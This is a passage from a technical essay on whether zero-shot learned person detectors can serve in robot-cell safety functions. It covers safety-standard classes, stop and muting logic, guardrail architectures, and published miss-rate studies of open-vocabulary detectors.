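The builder of the packing cell cannot do that for a zero-shot model that another company trained. Without other evidence, the detector would probably fall into Class III, where the scheme offers no route even for Level C. That seems too strict for a detector that can only add stops. ISO/IEC present the scheme as an example, not a requirement, and it has a follow-up in TS 22440. For some uses, simple logic shows that the model cannot weaken the protection.

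### Adding a stop or lowering the speed

Let R be 1 when the rated sensor finds the stop zone clear, and let M be 1 when the detector reports nobody. If the detector may only add stops, the arm runs when

R AND M = 1

The arm never runs while R is 0, whatever the detector's output. If the detector misses the worker, M stays at 1 and the arm does what it would have done without the camera. If the detector raises a false alarm, the work takes longer.

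Speed works the same way if the robot always uses the lower of two values:

speed = min(limit from the rated controller, speed chosen by the model)

A miss leaves the arm at a speed that the rated controller already allows.

This holds only if stopping is safe. Ding and colleagues' humanoid falls over when it loses power, and even a bolted arm may throw a box out of its gripper if it brakes too hard. The detector should therefore trigger a gentle stop and leave a hard stop to the sensor.

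The builder must also keep the stop zone large enough for full speed. Suppose the rated sensor is as fast as the camera, so the arm still takes one second to stop and the zone extends 1.6 metres. At half speed, with the same deceleration, the arm brakes in 0.375 seconds instead of 0.75. This reduces the total stopping time to 0.625 seconds and the zone to one metre. A builder who is short of floor space might choose the one-metre zone, reasoning that the detector slows the arm whenever someone approaches. But if the detector misses the worker, the arm is still at full speed when the worker crosses the line. The worker can reach the arm in 0.625 seconds, and the arm keeps moving for another 0.375. The smaller zone therefore moves the detector from Level C to A1, even though the software is the same.

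### Restoring a higher speed

Now suppose the builder openly counts on the lower speed. A rated sensor watches an outer zone, and the rated controller holds the arm at half speed while anything is in it, which justifies the one-metre stop zone. Pallets and forklifts also slow the arm. If they occupy the outer zone for an hour of every shift, the cell loses half an hour of production, or about 6%. To recover it, the builder lets the detector lift the limit whenever it reports nobody. With Q as 1 when the outer zone is clear, the arm runs fast when

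Q OR M = 1

One miss by the detector is now enough to remove the protection. The sensor correctly registers the worker and sets Q to 0, but the detector reports nobody, so M is 1 and the arm speeds up.

If the sensor misses a fraction a of entries and the detector a fraction m, and their misses are independent, the two arrangements fail at very different rates:

AND: a × m

OR: a + m − a × m

If a sensor misses one entry in a million and a detector misses one in a thousand, a person goes unnoticed under AND only when both miss, about once in a billion entries. Under OR, one miss is enough, so it happens slightly more than once in a thousand entries, and a better sensor would hardly help. These figures assume that the misses are independent, which is doubtful for two devices watching the same scene. Even if they are not, AND never does worse than the sensor alone, and OR never does better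 than the detector alone.

The detector may safely restore the arm's speed if the protection never depended on the slowdown. For instance, a builder who slows the arm with ADAR One's unrated warning outputs must still size the stop zone for full speed, which takes up the extra 0.6 metres of floor.

A runtime monitor could withdraw the detector's permission when its output looks doubtful, but then the protection would depend on how well the monitor catches missed detections.

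### Suspending the stop for a pallet

The packing cell loses 24 minutes a shift to outgoing pallets, and muting would recover all of that time. But ISO 13849, as quoted in SICK's *Safe material flow*, defines muting as the suspension of a safety function by the safety-related parts of the control system. A detector used to identify approaching pallets for muting is therefore at Level A1, even if its supplier sells it as a production aid.

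Automation Magazine's *The Leuze path to a safe solution* reports that IEC 62046, the standard on applying protective equipment that detects people, requires at least two independent signals for conventional muting. Older rules quoted by the automation company ABB require the two signals to come from separate hard-wired sources, and muting must end as soon as the first of them changes. If the signals do not last throughout muting, a wrong sequence or an expired time limit must lock the machine out or prevent a restart. In the cell, the sources could be two light barriers along the conveyor. A pallet 1.2 metres long blocks both in a known order and for a known time, a pattern that a person walking through would be unlikely to reproduce by accident.

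The detector would replace this check of length and timing with a judgement about appearance. If it mistook a bending worker for a stack of boxes, it would switch the sensor off just as the worker went in. A second camera with the same model would hardly count as an independent signal. Even a correct detection can be dangerous, because somebody may be walking out of sight behind the pallet on the conveyor.

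Builders can reverse the detector's role by keeping both light barriers and giving the detector a veto. The sensor is then muted only if

barrier 1 AND barrier 2 AND P = 1

where P is 1 when the detector finds a pallet and no person. A wrong P either causes a needless stop or leaves ordinary muting as it was. The veto could help against people who block the barriers on purpose, since Automation Magazine says that muting applications repeatedly allow manipulation. But it saves no time compared with ordinary muting.

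Much of the time savings can be achieved without any recognition. IPE Search's *Safer alternatives to muting* describes two safety laser scanners that form a vertical protective field across the conveyor. Distance sensors on both sides measure the position and width of the load, and the safety system opens only the matching part of the field. The system still detects a person walking alongside the load, and the design reaches PL d. For a cell with a fixed conveyor, this looks better than a detector. A detector would be more useful where goods arrive in irregular shapes or follow no fixed path, but there it would need its own safety claim.

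### Envelopes and guardrails

Two recent proposals give the model more freedom and put the limits around it. Both deal mainly with AI that plans or controls movement.

The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS developed one of them for Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025. The institute's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that carries a cube to a target while a worker enters the shared space in various ways. The program that plans the arm's path learned by trial and error, so there is no guarantee about what it will do. The team identified which risk factors from a generic AI list affected this system and chose countermeasures that act while the robot is running. Together, these countermeasures form an "AI Safety Envelope" that protects, monitors and checks the planner. Fraunhofer IKS presents it as an implementation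 of the architectural measures in TR 5469.

The team ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each countermeasure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and using all of them together raised it further. The envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely without it. Fraunhofer IKS calls the resulting loss of productivity acceptable, but its account gives no figures for safety or productivity. It also claims that the envelope turns an unreliable AI function into a dependable subsystem, which a simulation cannot establish. The paper on this work, *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026), makes the more cautious claim that the results indicate effective measures.

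The result also carries over only partly to perception. An envelope can block a planned movement that would come too close to the worker's position. But a detector's error is in that position itself, so the envelope needs to get the position from another source.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap as part of a broader argument. It argues that safety training improves a model's usual behaviour but does not stop a wrong decision from reaching the motors. A purely physical filter can prevent a collision, but it cannot detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous. The paper therefore proposes a monitoring layer that assesses risk, a "decision gate" that rejects unsuitable plans and an "action gate" that limits the commands to the motors. No command may bypass these gates. The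 guardrail should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it guards, and as little training data as possible.

The main example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. The monitoring layer sets a keep-out region around the child, with a clearance of 1 metre instead of the 0.3 metres that would be enough for collisions alone. The action gate then slows the robot and steers it to another spot. If the monitoring layer has not detected the child, the action gate has no region to enforce, however well its software works.

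Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. When the guardrail is itself a foundation model, it may share training data with the model it checks and fail on the same cases. They base their argument on gaps in the alternatives and illustrate the design with examples, but they don't test it. There is a strong case for a separate authority over the motors, but a much weaker one for including a learned monitor in it, at least where a rated sensor can do the job. In the packing cell, the rated sensor and the fail-safe controller already form an action gate that doesn't need a model to find the worker first.

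### Relying on a layer that carries no claim

Workers may come to rely on the detector, as they may on a forklift's warning camera. This matters little for the hazard that the rated sensor covers, because the builder sized that sensor's zone for somebody who walks straight in.

Reliance on the detector matters more for hazards that the safety sensor does not cover. If the sensor is a laser scanner near the floor, the detector may also stop the arm for someone who leans in above the scanner's plane. A worker who has come to expect this has no protection if the detector misses them. The builder cannot count the detector as protection against that hazard and needs another measure, such as a higher barrier.

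Managers may also rely on a model placed behind conventional safeguards. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) states that some machine-learning applications in industry already run as assistance functions and could eventually qualify as safety functions. Such a change calls for a new assessment but can happen without one.

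A simple check is to repeat the risk assessment with the detector switched off. If the cell then falls short of PL d, the detector is performing a safety function, even if the documents don't classify it as one. Staff should also test the rated sensor with the detector off, because a detector that always stops the arm first can hide a fault in the sensor.

A human supervisor can add to the risk. In an example from ISO/IEC, a driver who does not know about black ice takes over from an automated car because he sees no reason for its caution. An operator might likewise override an arm that slows down for no visible reason, so the override must leave the rated limits in place.

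### How much production a bounded model can recover

The other objection is that a model that only adds stops is hardly worth buying. It recovers none of the 24 minutes the cell loses to pallets, and every false alarm adds to the loss. ISO/IEC describe a general form of this problem, in which overly simple limits around a learned component make it behave like the limiter and remove its benefit.

The objection is correct for the pallets. But a model can also be useful in production while the rated sensor protects the worker. If the detector found crooked boxes and the arm corrected them, eliminating half of the worker's 16 one-minute visits, the cell would gain eight minutes a shift, a third of the time lost to the pallets. The worker would also spend half as much time near the arm. A wrong detection would result in a badly stacked box.

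This arrangement also preserves the main attraction of zero-shot models. The prompt is no longer a safety-related parameter, so an engineer can change it for a new product without reopening the safety assessment.

Some machines, such as excavators, have no conventional safety function that could back up the model. Wolny and colleagues expect that AI safety functions may permit kinds of production that the limits of traditional safeguards now rule out. On such machines, and wherever a model is allowed to lift a speed limit or suspend a stop, somebody has to show that the model itself misses people rarely enough.

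## The case for certifying a model for a bounded task

Some safety researchers think a safety claim can rest on a learned model itself, within narrow bounds. The builder freezes the weights so that the deployed model is the one the engineers tested. The builder also limits the model to a single task, such as detecting people on one floor, and declares the operating conditions under which the claim holds.

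This view does without a formal definition of "person". Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper from Fraunhofer IKS, point out that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, and that "the training data represent the specification". Written limits define which images the task covers, and labels define the correct answers. The builder then claims a measured miss rate within those limits, not a proof. Conventional sensors, such as Sonair's, also come with limits.

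A declared limit protects people only if something enforces it. A light meter can stop the arm when the hall gets too dark. No comparable instrument can detect a visitor's costume, so the builder depends on people following a clothing rule at the door.

### Guidance from the car industry

Machinery standards give little guidance on such a claim. CEN, a European standards body, excludes safety systems that contain AI, including safety-related sensors, from its technical report on machine learning (2022). Kurzidem and colleagues therefore borrow a procedure from ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024).

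ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two older car standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 applies to systems with complex sensors such as cameras. One example of a functional insufficiency is a working camera and computer failing to detect a worker bent double over a pallet.

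ISO acknowledges in the introduction to its document that it cannot give detailed requirements that would make the risk acceptably low, because the uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Each project must therefore write its own assurance argument, a structured case that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. An assessor must then judge whether the argument is convincing, without a general pass mark. Developers derive the requirements for the model partly from a definition of its possible inputs and partly from weaknesses found in operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). In its slides, exida (2025) warns that it can be unclear how to meet the requirements on data.

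Firmer rules may come from ISO, which on 7 October 2026 registered a project for a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, that is to contain general requirements. A news report by 王 (2026), *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, describes a project under joint Chinese and American leadership to set measurable limits and deal with the opacity of large models. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, cites a limit for automated driving of one failure in 10,000 operating hours, which developers would divide among the AI subsystems. That is 10⁻⁴ per hour, a hundred times the upper limit for PL d, so machine builders could not adopt it unchanged.

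### Person detection at Fraunhofer IKS

Kurzidem and colleagues use a five-activity lifecycle from ISO/PAS 8800: setting requirements, specifying and collecting data, choosing algorithms, evaluating performance and mitigating weaknesses. Developers repeat these activities until the evidence supports the assurance argument. In the team's example, which resembles the packing cell, people and automated guided vehicles (AGVs) share a production hall with a fixed robot arm. The arm must stop for a person but keep working when an AGV passes.

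The requirements start from an ordinary risk assessment, which yields the goal that a forceful collision between the arm and a person should be improbable. The team splits this goal among mechanical safeguards, software and the model. The model must keep its rate of missed people "sufficiently low" within the declared conditions. The team sets this limit at PL b, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The packing cell needs PL d, which is ten times stricter. Kurzidem and colleagues think nobody can derive definite performance requirements for a model at the outset, so they expect to revise theirs with each round.

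To build the dataset, the team first lists the operating conditions under three headings: the environment (dust, light, temperature), moving elements (people, vehicles, carried objects) and scenery (layout, background, things that block the view). Each entry includes limits and assumptions, such as a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a limb speed of 2 metres per second for human movement. Three ceiling cameras then record colour and depth images of a robot arm in a laboratory from different angles, and the team labels the people and AGVs in them.

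The team seeks out and collects more scenes that are hard for typical detectors. If a model turns out to be sensitive to a factor missing from the operating conditions, the team adds it. This is sensible, but it means engineers discover part of the specification from failures, and they can add only the factors behind failures they have already found.

Kurzidem and colleagues consider publicly available object detectors and add motion detection from classical computer vision, which uses no AI. The motion detection is meant to catch people the detector misses because of a strange posture or a protective suit. But every passing AGV would also stop the arm. Letting the detector overrule the motion signal would prevent this, but it is as risky as letting the detector mute a sensor. Motion detection also doesn't help someone who has fallen and is lying still.

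The evaluation used 2,520 pictures with 7,532 labelled people. The detector missed 1,897 of them, or about 25%. The team had filled the test set with hard cases, including people who were fully covered, so the figure does not show how often the detector would miss someone on an ordinary working day. It is still far from the target, and the team considers combining several pictures in a row. If the arm stops as soon as any one of n pictures shows a person, the detector fails only when it misses the person in all n:

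0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵, which holds from n = 9

The chance of the model missing a person in nine pictures in a row is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. PL b is defined in failures per hour, so comparing the two requires knowing how often people enter. With two entries an hour and nine pictures for each, the failure rate is 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, just within the limit for PL b. With three entries an hour, it rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, just over the limit.

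The extra pictures also take time. At five pictures a second, a person whom the detector finds only in the ninth picture has walked another 2.6 metres in 1.6 seconds. The builder must add that distance to the stop zone. At 30 pictures a second the extra distance is only 0.4 metres, but pictures taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, which undermines the calculation's assumption that the misses are independent.

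Kurzidem and colleagues state this assumption openly and add that it amounts to having no systematic errors. It does not hold for their own test pictures. The detector had trouble with a person bending down to tie a shoe and with another hidden behind a box, and either could easily stay in that position for nine pictures. If someone stays in such a position throughout one visit in a hundred and the model never recognises it, at two visits an hour the model misses somebody about once in 50 hours. That rate is 2,000 times the limit for PL b, however many pictures the software combines.

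The team also warns against mean average precision, a common overall score for detectors, because a model can score well on it and still have systematic errors. The team suggests counting misses and also testing properties of the model, such as whether adding a small, precisely defined amount of noise to clear pictures causes no more than 0.01% new errors. This test can expose a fragile model, but even a model unaffected by noise may miss everyone who crouches.

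Mitigation can change any earlier step, including the requirements if the model cannot meet them. The team sorted the dangerous scenes into blocked views, unusual postures and unexpected appearance. It chose several cameras for blocked views and motion detection for unusual postures. For unexpected appearance, it suggested more varied training pictures or techniques that adapt a model to new surroundings. Each change requires another evaluation, which the white paper does not cover.

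Fraunhofer IKS is building a prototype with its sister institute IGCV. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, the arm runs at full speed while a person is in the outer zone, slows down when they enter the middle zone and stops when they enter the inner zone. AGVs do not affect its speed. The 25% miss rate does not support the institute's claim of reliable detection even in difficult cases, at least for the detector on its own. In late 2025 the researchers presented the project to engineers and people from TÜV, the German inspection organisations. Fraunhofer IKS still calls the safety of AI components an open issue.

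### A gate that recognises faces

Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson's bachelor's thesis, written with the Swedish research institute RISE, applies the same car guidance, along with ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1, to a gate camera. The system recognises approved workers by their faces, unlocks the gate and switches the rotating machine inside to a low-energy mode. The risk assessment assigns performance level c (PL c) to the recognition function.

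The students trained a small neural network on 1,800 webcam pictures: 650 of each of themselves, 200 of a third person and 300 labelled "unknown". They tried the pictures in colour, in greyscale and cropped to the face. The greyscale version did best, with an average accuracy of 97.6% over five runs. Before they changed the training procedure, the same version had reached only 76%. The test set had about 180 pictures, so 97.6% means roughly four errors.

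Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson acknowledge that their system is a conceptual demonstration, not a certifiable product. All the pictures came from one collection, so the test pictures closely resemble the training pictures. The system also has no second channel, fault diagnosis or independent monitoring. They note that models with similar overall accuracy can differ greatly in how often they reject people who should not enter. That rejection rate cannot be measured with their data, because the "unknown" pictures show background, objects and noise rather than the visitors, contractors and children whom the gate must keep out.

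The thesis also shows how easily a target that sounds strict can fall short. The students want the system to admit at most 1% of unauthorised people. They expect about ten uses a year, so they translate this into one wrong admission in ten years. Over 87,600 hours, that is a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which falls in PL a. PL c requires a rate almost four times lower.

The project shows that two students can complete much of the lifecycle paperwork. They linked each hazard to a requirement and a test, and stored a checksum for every picture to reveal later changes. An assessor would need such records for any learned safety function. The assessor would also need a model whose test results apply outside the room where its makers took the pictures.

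### The draft standard for industrial AI

ISO and IEC are writing TS 22440, the specification that would close this gap for industry, as the successor to their report TR 5469. They first planned a single document, but on 6 May 2024 they deleted that project and registered Part 1 of a series instead. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is drafting the specification, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

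Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. All three cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Designers are to use Part 1 with the functional safety standards that already apply, so the builder of the packing cell would still have to meet ISO 13849-1.

The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. At the end of June, Reynolds & Moore (2026), a firm whose engineer Jordan Punch votes in the working group, was still teaching from a draft and warned that the content might change. The programme of a training course at MassRobotics suggests that the specification will cover a safety lifecycle for AI that fits into the ordinary one, AI-specific failure modes, and ways to reduce the risk. These sources don't show what evidence the specification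 will require for a person detector, or whether it will allow a model whose training data the builder has never seen.

Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, described the group's direction in a mailing-list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025). He wants AI developers to adopt the habits of safety engineers, such as managing requirements, controlling versions and proving that a concept is valid. He thinks that if an accident happened today, anyone who had used AI in a safety function would have to justify the risk, but that one day they might have to justify not using it. A talk abstract published by exida is less optimistic. It describes the path as longer than expected and leaves open whether the proposed methods are suitable or whether crucial ones are still missing.

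### Pretraining data that the builder cannot inspect

Freezing the weights and narrowing the task are as easy with a zero-shot model as with any other, but the data step is much harder. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for developers to state what a dataset must contain, analyse how gaps in it could cause harm, and verify the finished collection. The builder of the packing cell can do none of this for pictures that another company gathered for other purposes. If the training data serve as the specification, then that company wrote the specification for the cell's stop function, and the builder cannot inspect it.

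Publishing the data would only partly help. Looking at a billion pictures for one second each would take 32 years without a break. An engineer could use software to search them for crouching people, but that software would probably be another learned model that also misses some.

Access to the training data matters because the data can explain failures. Kurzidem and colleagues attribute the trouble with unusual postures to datasets in which people mostly stand or walk upright. If the dataset is a manageable size, an engineer can count the crouching people and add more if there are too few. With a zero-shot model, the engineer discovers such a gap only when a test happens to reveal it, and cannot tell whether similar gaps exist.

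The same objection applies, more weakly, to the public detectors that Kurzidem and colleagues consider, because the team did not collect the detectors' training data either. A builder who buys a light curtain doesn't see its circuit diagrams, but the maker shows them to an assessor. A model supplier could likewise let an assessor examine its training data, though the market for robot cells is probably too small to make that worthwhile.

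### Prompts and model versions

The prompt is part of the design, so a certificate would have to specify its exact wording, along with the label list and the threshold. Picking the prompt that scores best in a test can also make the miss rate look too low. Suppose an engineer tries twenty prompts on 1,000 test pictures of people, and each prompt would miss 1% of people in the long run. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the luckiest prompt will typically miss about five people instead of ten, and the engineer will report about half the true rate. One model's errors on the same pictures are partly related, so the effect is smaller but still present. Choosing the prompt on one set of pictures and measuring its misses on another, previously unused set avoids this problem.

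Many open-vocabulary detectors compute the prompt's embedding separately from the image, so an engineer can compute the embedding for "person" once, store it, and remove the text input from the running system. Nobody in production can then change the prompt or add "stack of boxes" to the list.

If the cell sends its pictures to an online service, the supplier can also change the model's weights at any time, and the old test results would no longer apply. That rules out such a service for a safety function unless the supplier guarantees a fixed version, and even then the stop would depend on an outside connection. A model with downloadable weights avoids both problems because the builder can keep a copy on the machine and compare its checksum at every start.

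Freezing the model is a drawback, though, when experience in the field reveals a risk. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying a model in that case, but the builder of the cell may lack the means to retrain a large one. Even if the supplier's next version recognises a worker whom the old one missed, it may miss others whom the old one recognised, so the builder has to repeat the whole evaluation before installing it.

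### Testing or training on site

Defenders of a bounded certificate can reply that the origin of the weights does not matter if the evidence comes from the site. The builder declares the conditions, photographs people in the cell under all of them, labels the pictures and measures how often the detector misses a person. The test set then provides the evidence that the training data can't. Such testing would also strengthen the case for moving the detector from Class III to Class II of TR 5469.

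A test on site measures how the model performs, regardless of how it was trained. But testing reveals failures only in scenes that somebody thought to stage, and without the training data the builder has fewer hints about which scenes to stage. Showing statistically that a model meets performance level d (PL d) would also take a discouragingly large number of pictures.

If the test shows too many misses, the builder can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on labelled pictures from the site. This restores the builder's ability to correct a known weakness. But fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for everything else, so it may get better at detecting crouching workers and worse at detecting people in raincoats.

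| Approach | Use of labelled pictures from the site | Weights | Still zero-shot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | Measuring misses | As supplied | Yes |
| Choose prompt and threshold on site | Choosing the settings, then measuring misses on new pictures | As supplied | Arguably |
| Fine-tune on site | Training, then measuring misses on new pictures | Changed | No |

Even the first approach requires much of the photographing and labelling that zero-shot models are attractive for avoiding. Labelling the 7,532 people in the Fraunhofer test set would take about 21 hours at ten seconds each. If a plant changes its layout beyond the declared conditions, it has to repeat at least part of that work before the arm may run at full speed.

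A stop function also gains little from an open vocabulary. The products on the pallet change, but the function only has to detect people, and an ordinary detector trained for that one class would do the same job with a smaller and better-known dataset. The remaining reason to prefer a zero-shot model is that its broad pretraining might help it recognise people a narrower detector misses, such as someone in a protective suit or lying on the floor. If it did so consistently, the builder might reasonably accept the unknown training data.

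## How zero-shot detectors perform when conditions change

Supporters of zero-shot models expect broad pretraining to protect a detector against distribution shift. An ordinary detector trained on two thousand pictures of one floor learns from one camera position, a handful of workers and a few weeks of lighting. A zero-shot model is trained on millions of captioned pictures that vary far more, so a new skylight or a repainted wall will probably resemble something in its training data. Sceptics reply that this is the wrong kind of variety, because most photographs of people show them upright and at eye level, and very few show a packer from the ceiling.

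To find out who is right, researchers have to score both kinds of detector before and after a change and compare how far each score drops. Few studies do this. Most compare a zero-shot model with a trained one under a single set of conditions, which helps a builder choose a detector for the floor as it is now but not predict how it will perform after the next rebuild.

### The changes a factory brings

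At least eight kinds of change matter to a camera above a robot cell.

| Shift | Example in the packing cell | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Low winter sun comes through a door and falls on the pallet | Daily and seasonal |
| Camera position | A forklift knocks the mast and tilts the camera | Sudden |
| Lens dirt | Cardboard dust settles on the lens | Weeks |
| Occlusion | A stack of boxes hides the worker from the chest down | Seconds |
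| Clothing and protective equipment | A cleaner arrives in a hooded white suit | Certain days |
| Unusual posture | The worker kneels to cut a strap | Seconds |
| New products | The line switches from boxes to tall rolls of foil | Each changeover |
| Layout changes | A second conveyor appears in the background | A few times a year |

What a builder can do about a change depends on how quickly it happens. Someone who plans a new layout can photograph it and repeat the test before the arm runs again. There is no time to retest when a worker suddenly kneels behind a stack of boxes, so the detector has to handle postures and occlusion from its first day in service.

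New products and layouts can affect how well a detector finds people, even though the people haven't changed. A roll of foil can hide part of a worker, or look enough like a person to cause false alarms. Somebody may then raise the detection threshold, which makes the detector more likely to miss people.

The changes also occur together. With only three levels for each of the eight shifts, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, and ten pictures of each would make more than 65,000. In practice, every test covers a small selection of these combinations, and its result depends on who chose them.

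### What average precision and F1 leave out

Researchers usually count a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box enough, often by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Recall is the share of people present for whom the detector returns a correct box, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. A safety function needs the missed-detection rate, which is one minus recall, measured at the threshold the cell uses and on the people the arm could hurt.

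Published studies often report the F1 score instead, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.80 has the same F1, 0.89, as one with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1.00. But the first misses one in five people, while the second finds everyone and a fifth of its boxes are false alarms.

Average precision (AP) is further from what a builder needs, because it doesn't measure performance at any single threshold. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, records precision and recall at each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Many benchmarks repeat this for ten overlap limits from 0.5 to 0.95 and average the results. When there are several object classes, they also average over the classes and call the result mean average precision (mAP). Papers usually multiply the score by 100.

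A detector with an AP of 58 for "person" could therefore miss more or less than 42% of people, and the AP gives no way to work out the true miss rate. A box drawn too wide lowers the AP, although it would stop the arm just as well. A box with a score of 0.05 around a bent worker can raise the AP, but a cell with a threshold of 0.5 would discard it.

Both scores also fail to show which people a detector misses. Suppose engineers compare two detectors for the packing cell on 2,000 pictures that each show one person.

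| Group | People | Detector A finds | Detector B finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or walking | 1,800 | 1,791 | 1,710 |
| Bending over the pallet | 160 | 152 | 144 |
| Lying on the floor | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,943 (97.2%) | 1,884 (94.2%) |

If each detector also raises 30 false alarms, A has an F1 of 0.98 and B has an F1 of 0.96, so engineers who choose by F1 will install A. But if A never draws a box around someone on the floor, at any threshold, its AP at an overlap limit of 0.5 could still reach 98, because it can detect the other 1,960 of the 2,000 people. Detector A would then miss a worker who trips beside the pallet for as long as they lie there.

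The people on the floor make up 2% of the test, so missing them can lower a detector's recall by at most two points. If the engineers had staged ten such pictures instead of 40, A's recall would have risen to 98.6% without any change to the detector. Reporting the misses separately for each group, with the number of people in it, would in principle fix this, though the result would still be a rate per picture rather than a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH).

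### Tests on people

Recent work includes at least three zero-shot tests in which people are the main concern. None of them took place in a factory.

In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four open-vocabulary detectors on 14,980 pictures taken under trees, with 20,895 labelled people. People in these pictures are small, partly hidden and hard to tell from the background. Without training on such pictures, the detectors reached an average precision (AP) for "person" of 54 to 58 and an average recall of 66 to 74%.

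The team then fine-tuned each detector on site pictures with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the pretrained ones unchanged. The AP for "person" rose by 11 points for GLIP, 6.5 for Grounding DINO, and about one each for OmDet-Turbo and OWLv2. OWLv2's gain is smaller than the variation between training runs. For people in clutter, fine-tuning therefore hardly helped two of the four detectors, which is a fairly good result for pretraining.

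The result is poor for a stop function, but the evaluation makes it hard to say how poor. It counts boxes of any score, up to 100 per picture, so a cell that used a sensible score threshold would find fewer people. It also averages over overlap limits as strict as 0.95, which no stop function needs.

The most useful test for posture comes from Gritt Robotics, whose robots work among crews on solar construction sites. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) rendered 200 building-site scenes by computer, first with the people standing upright and then with them in poses from a library the team had collected to study kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers. They kept everything else fixed, including the camera and the light, which allows a before-and-after comparison that most studies lack.

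When the poses changed, the share of the 968 people that OWLv2 found with the prompts "person" and "worker" fell by 14.7 percentage points. A crouching person also takes up less of the picture, and when the team matched the figures by height, the loss shrank to 10 points. On a stricter subset of 130 people, chosen to avoid crowding and cropped figures, the loss was no longer statistically clear.

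YOLO11s, a small conventional detector, lost about 17 points in the same test, with an uncertainty interval of 14.4 to 20.3 points that includes OWLv2's loss. The test provides little evidence that broad pretraining protected OWLv2 against unusual postures.

Rendered people are an imperfect substitute for real ones. Replacing one set of standing figures with another raised YOLO11s's recall by about 17 points, which is as large as the effect of posture. The comparison between poses avoids this problem because it uses the same figures in each pose, but the absolute recall is not a reliable forecast for a real site.

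Agarwal and colleagues also give a likely reason why detectors struggle with such poses. Their automatic labelling system discards people whose joints it cannot locate with confidence. By four checks, kneeling and bent workers passed this filter only 0.26 to 0.66 times as often as everyone else, and they made up about 2% of the pictures that remained. Filtering can therefore remove crouching people from a dataset that originally included them. The companies behind large pretrained models may filter their pictures similarly.

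The third test used general vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, on recordings from mobile robots moving among people and obstacles. The versions tested had seven to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models had to label each of 34,912 frames as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. A frame counted as unsafe if the robot touched something or came within a set distance of it, from 35 to 60 centimetres depending on the robot.

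The best setting labelled 73.4% of the frames correctly, but 71.6% of the frames were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have done almost as well. No setting recognised more than 1.06% of the 1,419 unsafe frames, or about 15. As in the worked example, the overall accuracy hides poor results on one group, here the unsafe frames, which matter most.

The result is less damning than it looks, because a model that answers "potentially unsafe" at the moment of contact has still raised an alarm. Farooq and colleagues therefore also checked whether the models gave a warning before each of 86 unsafe events. With the best settings, the models warned before 84. At most 19 warnings came in time to stop but no more than five seconds earlier than necessary, and most came too early.

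For a stop function, an early warning is a nuisance but a late one is dangerous. Of the 24 settings in this part of the study, even the one with the fewest late or missing warnings had 17 events, about one in five, in which the warning came too late to stop the robot or never came. The prompt did not include the distances that defined an unsafe frame, so the models had to infer how close was too close, whereas a rated scanner measures that distance directly.

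In factories and warehouses, engineers mostly train a detector for the specific site. *Multi-Camera Worker Tracking in Logistics Warehouse Considering Wide-Angle Distortion* (2025) describes a system that tracks workers with 19 cameras and a fine-tuned YOLOv8x model. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) describes tracking people under an industrial crane with laser sensors instead of cameras, using models retrained for the overhead view. Both settings are similar to the packing cell, but neither paper shows how a zero-shot model would perform there.

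*A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports workshop tests of a learned model in low light and with people partly hidden. Under extreme occlusion, almost no useful human features remained, which the paper describes as a problem for every visual method. That seems right, because training cannot make a model detect a worker the camera cannot see. When a full pallet hides a worker, a second camera helps more than a better model.

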